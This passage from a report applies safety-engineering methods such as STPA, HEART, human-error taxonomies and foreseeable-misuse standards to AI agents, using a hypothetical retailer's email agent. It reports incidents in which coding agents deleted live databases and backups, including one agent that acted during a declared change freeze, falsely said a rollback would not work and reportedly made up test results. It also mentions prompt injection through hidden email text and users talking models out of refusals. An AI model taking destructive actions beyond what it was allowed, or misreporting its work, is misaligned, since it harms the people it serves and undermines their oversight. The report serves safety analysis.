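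*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. After an introduction to STPA and FMEA, the participants discussed how they might use them. The paper concluded that both methods could bring useful structure to work that was inconsistent from team to team, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Most of the interviews lasted an hour and recorded first impressions, so they reveal more about whether practitioners want to use the methods than about what hazards the methods would find.

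The fourth step of STPA is difficult to apply to a trained neural network, because an analyst cannot read a network to see why it might give an unsafe command, as they can with a conventional controller's program. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) replaces much of this reasoning with tests. It deals with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, and its example is a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest.

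The method divides the flight into three phases (take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing) and tests the trained drone in each separately. It then adds disturbances such as winds of up to 40 miles an hour, late commands, or a sensor with up to half its view blocked. When a disturbance leads to a hazard, the developers change the reward or the training conditions and repeat the analysis. If gusts disrupt the landings, for example, they can train with stronger winds and penalise hard touchdowns.

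The tests cover only disturbances that someone thought to include, and Senczyszyn and colleagues accept that the tests cannot guarantee safety. The traditional first step may be just as valuable as the tests. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, and if it comes closer, the system must detect this and prevent a collision. But the drone is allowed to fly at up to 15 metres a second, fast enough to cover 0.25 metres in a sixtieth of a second, so if it were heading straight for a tree it would have almost no time to react. A team could notice this from the written requirements before training anything.

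*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends the control structure to include the development process and the individual layers of the neural network, and applies the extended method to automatic emergency braking. The development process is the more promising addition, as it was in the similar extension of HAZOP. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that link each part of a control loop to weaknesses specific to AI. The paper covers a simple loop and leaves systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, for later work.

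### Duties with no named owner

STPA can also treat managers as controllers. Carlucci and colleagues did this in their June 2026 study of a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They combined STPA with a related method that checks an early description of a system for missing controllers, commands and feedback. They compiled this description from legislation and AI companies' safety frameworks, because the companies do not publish one. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

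Four duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter;
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the AI's work;
- reporting incidents.

The risk assessments and summaries correspond to legal obligations, so outsiders should be able to see who is responsible for them. The documents described how companies enforce several kinds of restriction, but not who writes the rules behind them. They named someone with the authority to widen an AI system's use before an audit, but nobody with a matching authority to narrow it.

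Listing the commands in a table makes this last gap easy to find, even when a well-written document hides it. Suppose the retailer's head of sales is authorized to let the agent issue refunds as well as edit records, but nobody is authorized to withdraw that permission. A supervisor who notices wrong refunds can then only complain, because no controller can give the "withdraw permission" command that the retailer needs.

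These findings concern published documents. A company may well have staff responsible for all four duties, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They also do not rank the gaps, because they had no data on how often anything goes wrong.

They add that other analysts, working from the same documents, would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Parallel HAZOP-style analyses have the same weakness. Here the analysts also used a language model to generate some candidate scenarios, which may have influenced what they considered. A written control structure at least lets others see and challenge the choices behind it. The retailer could have two people separately draw one for the email agent. If only one includes the warehouse program, only that person is likely to find the cancelled table.

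## Operator error

STPA treats a human supervisor as another controller, who can give a harmful command for many of the same reasons a program can. Psychologists and safety engineers have also studied human error specifically, and they distinguish a few recurring kinds because a remedy that works for one can be useless for another.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies human error by what the person intended. An error is a *slip* or a *lapse* if the actions did not go as planned, and a *mistake* if they did but the plan was wrong. Knowingly breaking a rule is a *violation*. HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) uses the same categories and illustrates them with real accidents.

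A slip is an error in carrying out an action. A chemist at a works that made two similarly named products swapped some figures while calculating how much of an alkaline ingredient each reaction needed. One batch received only 70 per cent of the right amount, and the resulting explosion destroyed the plant. A lapse is a failure of memory. A tanker driver had almost finished loading flammable liquid when a telephone rang. He ignored it for five minutes, then closed the valves and went to answer it. When he came back, he drove off with the hose still attached and spilled about a tonne.

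Slips and lapses happen to skilled people, who do familiar work without thinking about each step. According to HSE, training cannot eliminate them, but better design can make them rarer and less harmful. The chemical works needed a second person to check the calculation, and the tanker needed a device to stop it moving while the hose was connected.

A mistake is doing the wrong thing while believing it is right. One operator knew that a tank took about 30 minutes to fill. He didn't know that a wider pipe now filled it much faster, so he ignored the high-level alarms, sure that the tank could not be full yet. Telling him about the new pipe would have helped far more than a checklist. Training, clear procedures and better information are suitable remedies for mistakes. *Human factors*, by Australia's offshore regulator NOPSEMA, considers discipline inappropriate because nobody makes a mistake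 on purpose.

People usually commit violations to get a job done. Before the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, an operator's error left the reactor at dangerously low power during a test. The staff should have abandoned the test, but they kept improvising to save it. HSE recommends practice in abnormal situations and less time pressure for cases like this. Other violations call for a change to the rule or the workplace. A steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death had a harness but nowhere to attach it. (When a whole team gets used to breaking a rule, the problem becomes one of gradual drift.)

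Errors do not always fit one category. The furniture retailer's supervisor made a slip when she left the five-year limit out of her instruction to archive accounts. She then approved the command without opening the list. That was a violation if the retailer required her to open it, and otherwise a mistake about how far she could trust the agent. A reminder on the screen might catch the slip, but it would do little to change how far she trusted the agent.

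### Kletz on "human error"

Trevor Kletz disliked naming "human error" as the cause of an accident. He compared it to blaming a fall on gravity (repeated in Chemical Processing's *Henry David Thoreau of Process Safety*, 2025). The explanation is correct, but the only action it suggests is warning people to take more care.

His argument depends on three premises. People make errors at some rate, however well trained and motivated they are. Telling them to take more care hardly lowers that rate. Designers, however, can change equipment so that errors are harder to make or do less damage. If these premises are right, an investigator who stops at "human error" has picked the cause that a company can do least about.

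There is good evidence for the first and third premises. HSE repeats an estimate that people's actions or omissions contribute to up to 80 per cent of accidents. This is unsurprising, since people design, build, maintain and run everything in a plant, and it doesn't show what to change. The British railway studies that Reason describes are more informative. They found that a large share of the cases in which trains passed red signals happened at a fairly small number of signals. If a few careless drivers had been the main cause, the cases should have been spread more evenly along the track. Moving a badly placed signal helps every driver who passes it.

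The second premise holds better for slips than for violations. People choose to break a rule, so the prospect of getting caught can influence them, and HSE itself recommends routine monitoring.

People often object that some conduct deserves blame, such as coming to work drunk or silencing an alarm in order to sleep, and that colleagues may reasonably resent a company that never blames anyone. Reason accepts that errors are sometimes negligent and that people in dangerous jobs have a duty to be especially careful. But he thinks it is usually a bad mistake to treat error as a moral matter, partly because people judge an act by its result. The same lapse of attention, such as turning on the wrong switch, is embarrassing in a kitchen but can be catastrophic in a control room.

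Safety specialists often ask whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same. If so, dismissing the operator achieves little, because the replacement will face the same switch. If not, discipline may be fair, but the company still has to decide whether to accept a plant that one reckless person can destroy. Kletz's argument therefore still holds as advice on prevention, despite the objection, but it does not settle who is responsible.

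Amazon's account of an outage in December 2025 shows how little the label "operator error" explains. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, carry out some changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Standard's summary of the report, customers lost the use of a system for 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Amazon may well be right about the access controls, but The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company's AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as an operator, and that Amazon reportedly made review by a second person compulsory only after such incidents. Kletz would have advised that change to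 the review process.

### Putting a number on error

Engineers who build fault trees need a probability for "the operator closes the wrong valve", just as they need one for a stuck valve. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which the British specialist Jerry Williams proposed in 1985, is a widely used way to estimate it. An assessor chooses one of nine general types of task, each with a basic error probability, and then chooses from a list of 38 conditions that make errors more likely.

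Each condition has a maximum multiplier. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, give about 17 for an unfamiliar task, 11 for time pressure and 1.4 for boredom. Because a condition rarely applies in full, the assessor also judges what proportion of its effect is present. The formula is

P = P₀ × [(E₁ − 1) × A₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × A₂ + 1] × …

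where P₀ is the basic probability, each E is a maximum multiplier and each A is a proportion between 0 and 1. If 40 per cent of the effect of time pressure applies, for example, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5. The assessor treats any result above 1 as 1.

In a standard teaching example, an inexperienced operator has to isolate a bypass line at a plant that may soon close. The task consists of changing the state of a system by following a procedure, with some checking, and its basic error probability is 0.003. The assessor finds five conditions:

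| Condition | Maximum multiplier | Proportion | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The task requires the opposite of the usual technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| The operator misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

Multiplying 0.003 by all five factors gives about 0.27, so the operator would get the task wrong more than one time in four. Redesigning the task so that the usual technique worked would reduce the probability to about 0.045, while better morale alone would reduce it only to 0.24. This suggests that the engineers should start with the redesign.

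The figure of 0.27 is much less certain than it looks. HEART gives a range for each basic probability, and in this case the range alone puts the answer anywhere from about 7 per cent to more than 60 per cent. A second assessor who put the "opposite technique" proportion at 0.5 would get 16 per cent instead of 27. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the conditions act independently. Inexperience is likely to make an operator misjudge the risk, so the table may count one weakness twice.

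Tests of HEART have been fairly encouraging. In 1997, Barry Kirwan and colleagues asked 30 practitioners to estimate the error rates of 30 tasks whose true rates the researchers knew. Ten practitioners used HEART and the others used two rival methods. The estimates from all three methods correlated with the true rates, and no method was clearly best, but practitioners using the same method could have been more consistent. Bell and Williams later searched some 25,000 papers and found 180 that met their criteria. They concluded that 32 of HEART's 38 conditions could stay unchanged, in some cases because they had found no evidence against them. Williams invented HEART, and his company paid for part of the review.

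HSE warns companies against quoting precise, usually very low, probabilities of human error without recording their source. HEART seems more useful for comparing two designs of a task than for predicting how often someone will fail. An assessor who applied it to people supervising AI would also have to guess which of its nine task types covers reading an agent's proposed commands.

### The ironies of automation

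Automating an operator's work to avoid errors can make the remaining errors worse, as the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator's new job is to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

People are bad at watching for rare events, and their attention fades within about half an hour. They also lose skills they do not use. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on their years of running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. When the automation fails, something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than before, despite having less. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators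 get the least practice.

The best-known example is Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

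Holding the nose up was an error, but French investigators also found that the two co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude or handling unreliable speed readings there. The stall warning was also confusing, because it stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

Airline travel became much safer over the decades in which automation spread, and one crash does not show that automation made flying more dangerous. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this, because automation can prevent many accidents while leaving crews less able to handle the few failures that remain.

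Doctors may face the same problem. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

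### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing it. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but according to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but Lemkin later recovered the data himself. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly made up test results.

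The deletion was an internal error, because Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything and nobody attacked the system. The false statement about the rollback was another. Lemkin's own errors were smaller. He treated an instruction as if it could block changes, and at first he believed the agent about the rollback. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. Replit's designers had also allowed an agent doing development work to reach live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and live databases and a planning-only mode for the agent.

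The agent also wrote a confession saying that it had panicked. This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model will give a plausible explanation of its conduct whether or not the explanation is correct.

The second case involved more operator error. In early 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud equipment to match a written description and records what it has built in a "state file". Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

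Once the agent had the state file, it ran Terraform's "destroy" command to start again cleanly. Tom's Hardware reports that the file also covered DataTalks.Club, the course platform whose loss Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. The command removed the platform, its database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

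The faulty laptop setup was an operator error, and so was Grigorev's reliance on snapshots that the same command could delete. Terraform can list its planned changes before making them, but he also let the agent run both steps without reviewing the list, according to a passage from his account quoted in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026). One commenter replied that the purpose of having two steps is to read the list first.

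The agent's "destroy" command is harder to classify. The task was to remove duplicates, and the agent removed the real system, which makes the command an internal error. But the command matched the state file, and a hurried human contractor might have done the same, though a careful one would have asked why a live database was on the list. Grigorev's errors made the agent's error much more likely and also more damaging.

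### Trust and unread approvals

Experiments suggest that Lemkin's and Grigorev's trust was not unusual. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions from what they thought was an AI system. Of the 40 test suggestions, 12 were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 80 per cent of scans when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

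*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) compared management consultants working with and without GPT-4, then the leading model, on a business problem designed so that the model would tend to get it wrong. About 84 per cent of those without AI solved it, compared with 60 to 70 per cent of those with GPT-4. Current models would make fewer such errors. That should help on average, but by Bainbridge's reasoning it also gives people less reason to check the model's work and less practice at checking.

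There is older evidence that people approve requests without reading them. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installation, and *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17 per cent of users paid attention to the list. Only 3 per cent of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Android later began to ask for sensitive permissions when an app first needed them, so that the request was clearly connected to what the user was doing. An operator who approves an agent's commands usually knows more than a phone user, but may see far more requests.

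### Comparing the remedies

In a third such accident, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command removed the database and its backups and caused a 30-hour outage. The founder complained that the hosting company, Railway, had stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The Verge reports that the agent had used an access token that PocketOS had not realised was so powerful, and that PocketOS eventually got its data back.

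| Remedy | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Missing: the agent could reach live data | Missing: deletion protection came later | Missing: the token allowed far more than the task needed |
| Reversible actions | Worked once Lemkin tried | The snapshots went too; Amazon helped | The backups went too |
| Confirmation | An instruction, which the agent ignored | A preview, which Grigorev did not read | None |

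Limited permissions would probably have prevented all three deletions, and they work even when nobody is paying attention. They are inconvenient, though, because someone has to widen them whenever the agent has a legitimate reason to do more, and a busy team may be tempted to leave them wide.

Reversible actions also protect against errors that nobody predicted, if the agent cannot reach the backups and someone has tried restoring them. Grigorev now plans regular tests. The furniture retailer cannot take back an email once the agent has sent it, but a ten-minute delay before sending would give the supervisor time to cancel it.

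Confirmation is the weakest of the three because it depends on the operator's attention, so the agent should ask for it rarely. If the retailer's supervisor had to confirm 1,000 edits a day and each took 20 seconds to read, she would need more than five and a half hours and would soon stop reading them. If the agent asked only before closing an account with an undelivered order, perhaps a dozen times a day, she would need four minutes. The request should also show her what is unusual about the command. If it had shown that 60 of the accounts she was about to archive had opened that week, she would probably have noticed her slip. A program outside the agent has to enforce the confirmation, since Replit's agent carried on regardless.

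The retailer also needs a way to handle emails when it has to switch the agent off. At four minutes an email, answering 1,000 by hand takes about 67 hours, or a full day for nine people. If only three people still know how to do the work, they can answer about 340 in a day. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. The retailer could turn the agent off for one morning a month and count how many emails the staff answer and how many errors they make. It could also decide in advance who may switch the agent off and which emails the staff should answer first, such as those about the next day's deliveries.

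## Foreseeable misuse

Safety standards require designers to plan for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. European AI law now includes the same idea, which also matters in American lawsuits over harm that chatbots may have caused.

### One definition in three industries

Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in an international dictionary of electrical terms, takes the usual definition from a 1999 guide for people who write safety standards. ISO's machinery standard, *Safety of machinery* (2010), defines it in almost the same words, as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". Intended use is use that follows the instructions. A manufacturer cannot reduce its responsibilities just by writing stricter instructions, because it must still consider what people will do when they ignore them.

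A draft revision, also called *Safety of machinery* (2025), gives examples including a person's reflexes when a machine jams, a lapse of concentration, taking the "path of least resistance", and pressure to keep the machine running whatever happens. The revision was still open for public comment in September 2026, according to DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026).

For medical equipment, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) adds that foreseeable misuse can be by professionals as well as lay users, and can be intentional or unintentional. The definition may therefore cover a nurse who deliberately uses a device wrongly to spare a patient some pain.

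The road-vehicle standard, ISO (2022), covers hazards that driver assistance and automated driving can create even when nothing is broken. It distinguishes two kinds of misuse. *Direct misuse* can make the car behave dangerously, for example when a driver turns on a motorway function in a city and the car ignores a stop sign. *Indirect misuse* makes a dangerous situation harder to control or its consequences worse, for example when the driver falls asleep or a passenger unbuckles a seat belt. Under the standard, a car that cannot prevent or detect a foreseeable misuse has a design shortcoming.

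### Intent and predictability

A person's intent and the predictability of their conduct help to separate foreseeable misuse from other unwanted conduct. Intent mainly separates misuse from attack. Predictability determines whether the designer should have planned for the conduct, but it cannot identify an attack, because designers can predict many attacks too.

Neither question fully separates misuse from operator error or violation. Those terms describe what went wrong on the operator's side, whereas foreseeable misuse describes what the designer should have expected, so the same act can be both an operator error and a foreseeable misuse.

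| Case | What the person wants | Could the designer predict it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker ties back a safety gate | To finish sooner | Yes, if the gate slows the work | Violation and foreseeable misuse |
| A driver sleeps in a car that needs supervision | To get home | Yes | Foreseeable misuse, and often operator error too |
| Someone uses a general chatbot as a therapist | Comfort or advice | Yes | Foreseeable misuse, unless the company promotes this use |
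| A curious user talks a model out of a refusal | To see if it works | Yes | Attack, though without malice |

The standards disagree about cases like the safety gate. Designers following the machinery draft should consider why someone might defeat a safeguard, for instance because it slows production or prevents a task. For medical devices, the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, classes a hospital technician who disables a respirator's alarms because they are distracting as a case of "abnormal use", along with sabotage. The road-vehicle standard excludes deliberate alterations to the car.

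The machinery approach seems the most useful of these for preventing accidents. If a respirator sounds 40 false alarms a night, its manufacturer can predict that a technician will silence them, and can make the alarms more accurate. Putting the technician's act in the same category as sabotage removes the reason to look for that improvement.

In the road-vehicle standard's example of an inattentive driver, three things must go wrong together: the car steers wrongly, the driver is not watching, and the camera that monitors the driver fails to detect this. Suppose the steering makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, the driver is inattentive 5 per cent of the time, and the camera misses a tenth of that inattention. If the three are independent, they coincide once in 2 million hours. Now suppose the manufacturer makes the steering ten times more reliable, and drivers come to trust it so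 much that they are inattentive half the time. The three still coincide once in 2 million hours, so the increase in misuse cancels the improvement in steering.

The curious user is the hardest case to classify. She means no harm and has altered nothing, since she has only typed. Her conduct could count as misuse under the road-vehicle standard's definition, although the standard also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. This report counts it as an attack because she aims to defeat the safeguard, whereas the worker at the gate only wants to finish the job. Developers also have a practical reason to treat it as an attack, because the words that work for her will work for someone who does mean harm.

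### Design before warnings

The machinery draft sets an order for dealing with risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. The designer first changes the design to remove the hazard or reduce the risk, then adds safeguards against what remains, and finally warns users about any risk that is left. A warning cannot substitute for either of the earlier steps. Design changes come first because a feature of the design is likely to keep working, while people can defeat safeguards and ignore warnings.

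Suppose the worker opens the gate 200 times a shift to feed in material, and each opening takes 15 seconds. That adds up to 50 minutes a shift, so the worker will probably ignore a sign saying to keep the gate closed. The designer could move the feeding point outside the danger zone so that nobody needs to open the gate. If that is impossible, a faster gate would give the worker less reason to tie it open, and a sensor that is hard to fool would stop the machine if someone did.

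The furniture retailer can follow the same order when its sales staff forward spreadsheets of trade-fair contacts to the email agent. The best remedy is to give the staff an import tool, because they are misusing the mailbox to do a legitimate job. The retailer can then add a program that stops the agent from creating more than one customer record per email and, last, a line in the staff handbook.

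AI developers can also give users a reason to defeat safeguards. If a model refuses nurses' harmless medical questions, the nurses will learn to rephrase them, and some will share the phrasing that works. A more accurate filter can therefore reduce misuse even if it blocks fewer requests.

This order is harder to follow for a general chatbot. A developer can sometimes remove a hazard at its source, for instance by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. But the ability to respond warmly to a lonely person is useful to many people and risky for a few, so removing it would also do harm. The developer has to rely more on safeguards, such as detecting a crisis and connecting the person with human help.

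### How people use chatbots

A company can hardly call a use unforeseeable if that use is common in its own data. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, classified a large sample of messages from the company's consumer service. By mid-2025, more than 70 per cent of messages were unrelated to work. About 1.9 per cent concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 5.7 per cent concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care.

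The first share suggests that using a chatbot as a therapist is far from typical, but people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9 per cent comes to roughly 340 million. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. These figures are more than a year old and do not measure how often the chatbot helped or harmed anyone, but they are large enough that a developer has to plan for such conversations.

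People also act on medical advice from chatbots. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

### The EU AI Act

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The older definition mentions only people. Including interaction with other systems could cover another company's AI agent that sends the retailer's agent hundreds of requests an hour.

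The Act determines the intended purpose partly from sales materials. A company that advertises its chatbot as someone to talk to in hard times would therefore struggle to call such conversations misuse, even if its terms of use prohibit them.

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of intended use. It must reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls, and then inform the companies that deploy the system. This is essentially the order in the machinery standard. However, according to a recital of the Act, providers do not have to give a system extra training to deal with foreseeable misuse, although they are encouraged to consider it. For a language model, this may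 exempt providers from making one of the more effective design changes.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and the second is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The retailer's email agent and most general chatbots would probably not count as high-risk, so the duties would not apply to them.

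Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which a voluntary code of practice helps them meet. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Developers who sign it agree to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what other software people will build a model into and how much computing power the model will have when it runs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models against foreseeable harms.

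This partly answers the complaint that developers cannot analyse deployments they have not seen, because they can often predict the common ones. But the four risks every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and the risks to a teenager who confides in a chatbot do not clearly fall under any of them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

An American court may have to decide how far a chatbot's developer is responsible for foreseeable misuse. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the case summary *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, and dissuaded him from telling his parents.

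The parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which concerns defects in a product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

In its formal answer of November 2025, OpenAI argued that Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was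 programmed to act.

The argument from the terms of use is weak by the engineering standards. Terms of use are a form of warning, the last of the three steps, and a rule against discussing self-harm shows that OpenAI had foreseen such conversations. On the day the parents sued, the company also acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The 100 referrals are a better argument, because they concern what the product did. But a safeguard that repeatedly detects a crisis and lets the conversation continue may not be adequate.

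Engineering standards do not decide the case. In California, misuse generally excuses a manufacturer completely only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. A jury can still reduce damages for the user's own fault. The parents must still prove their allegations and show that a defect or negligence contributed to Adam's death.

The case is at an early stage. In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026), including the Raine case (California Superior Court, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Ethan Schulman, the judge now in charge, approved the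 lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side. None of these steps settles whether Adam's conduct was misuse.

Governments have also begun to sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October.

### Attackers and failure rates

Everything so far concerns people who do not want to cause harm. Security specialists often argue that methods designed for accidents fail against deliberate attacks, because an attacker chooses the worst moment and so cannot be assigned a failure rate, as equipment can.

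The reactor's fault tree gives an estimate of one complete loss of cooling in 40 years, which holds only if the main supply and the backup fail independently. An attacker who controls both the pump and the tank valve can shut off both at once on the hottest day of the year.

Testing has a similar weakness. Suppose one email in a million contains a phrase that makes the retailer's agent reveal another customer's address. With 1,000 emails a day, ordinary customers would trigger the fault about once in three years, but an attacker who discovers the phrase can trigger it with every email. The rule of three does not help, because the attacker has changed the mix of emails.

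The argument is right about these calculations, but attacks can still be counted. A retailer, for example, can record how many fraudulent emails arrive each month and how many succeed. These rates are useful for planning staff and budgets, but they can change overnight when attackers find a better method.

It also does not apply to the parts of a hazard study that need no rates. The machinery draft treats a cyberattack as another way of starting a hazardous event, not as a source of new hazards. This is reasonable for a press, which can crush a hand whether a fault or an intruder starts it. It also works fairly well for the email agent, whose database account limits what anyone can make it do. It works less well for an agent that can browse the web and write its own programs, because nobody can list everything an intruder might do with it.

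Bloomfield and Rushby describe another approach that doesn't need a rate. Designers of nuclear plants choose a worst credible event, such as the largest tsunami they consider possible, and build the plant to withstand it. The security counterpart is a *design basis threat*, a description of the attacker that the system must withstand. The retailer might assume someone who can send unlimited emails and knows about all the safeguards, but has no staff password. It would then treat an attempted attack as certain and check whether the safeguards would stop it. The retailer may have assumed too weak an attacker, since someone may eventually steal a password. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also want systems that can recover from threats beyond those their designers planned for.

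### Hazard studies extended to cyberattack

The process industry has a partial solution, often called a cyber HAZOP. Control-system and IT specialists join the operators and engineers, and the team divides the plant's computer network into zones and identifies the connections between them. The team asks what someone who gained control of each zone could make the plant do. It starts from physical consequences, so it pays more attention to a computer that can overheat a reactor than to one that prints reports.

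The team can reuse a HAZOP by going through its worksheet again and asking whether someone could cause each deviation through the network, and whether the same intrusion could disable the safeguards. For "no flow" in the cooling-water line, suppose one control computer runs the pump, both alarms and the roof tank's valve. An intruder in that computer could stop the water, silence the alarms and keep the valve shut, so none of the safeguards listed in the HAZOP would work. The team might recommend a valve that a spring opens when the water pressure drops, because nobody can override a spring through the network. The team can tell that this is an improvement without knowing how often attacks will happen.

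A cyber HAZOP that starts from an ordinary worksheet has the same omissions. An intruder may also combine several deviations, while a HAZOP team usually considers one at a time. Some harms also have no equivalent of the spring. If hidden text in an email makes the retailer's agent send out a customer's address, the nightly backup can restore every record but cannot undo the disclosure. The retailer would have to prevent it, for example by having a program outside the agent open only the record of the customer whose identity the program has verified. The program would enforce that limit whatever the hidden text contained, and would also stop the agent from opening the wrong Maria Lopez's record by mistake.

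## Operation under load

A system can also do harm because it has too much to do. Equipment may receive more than it can handle, people may have more to watch than they can take in, and an organisation may be under pressure to keep producing. The carrier strike at the furniture retailer involves the first two, through the slow database and the hundreds of held commands. It could also involve the third if the head of sales refused to switch the agent off on the busiest day of the year.

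### Too many alarms

On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and the operators spent about five hours trying to steady the plant. A valve that should have let liquid out of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. The liquid backed up and eventually flooded part of the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

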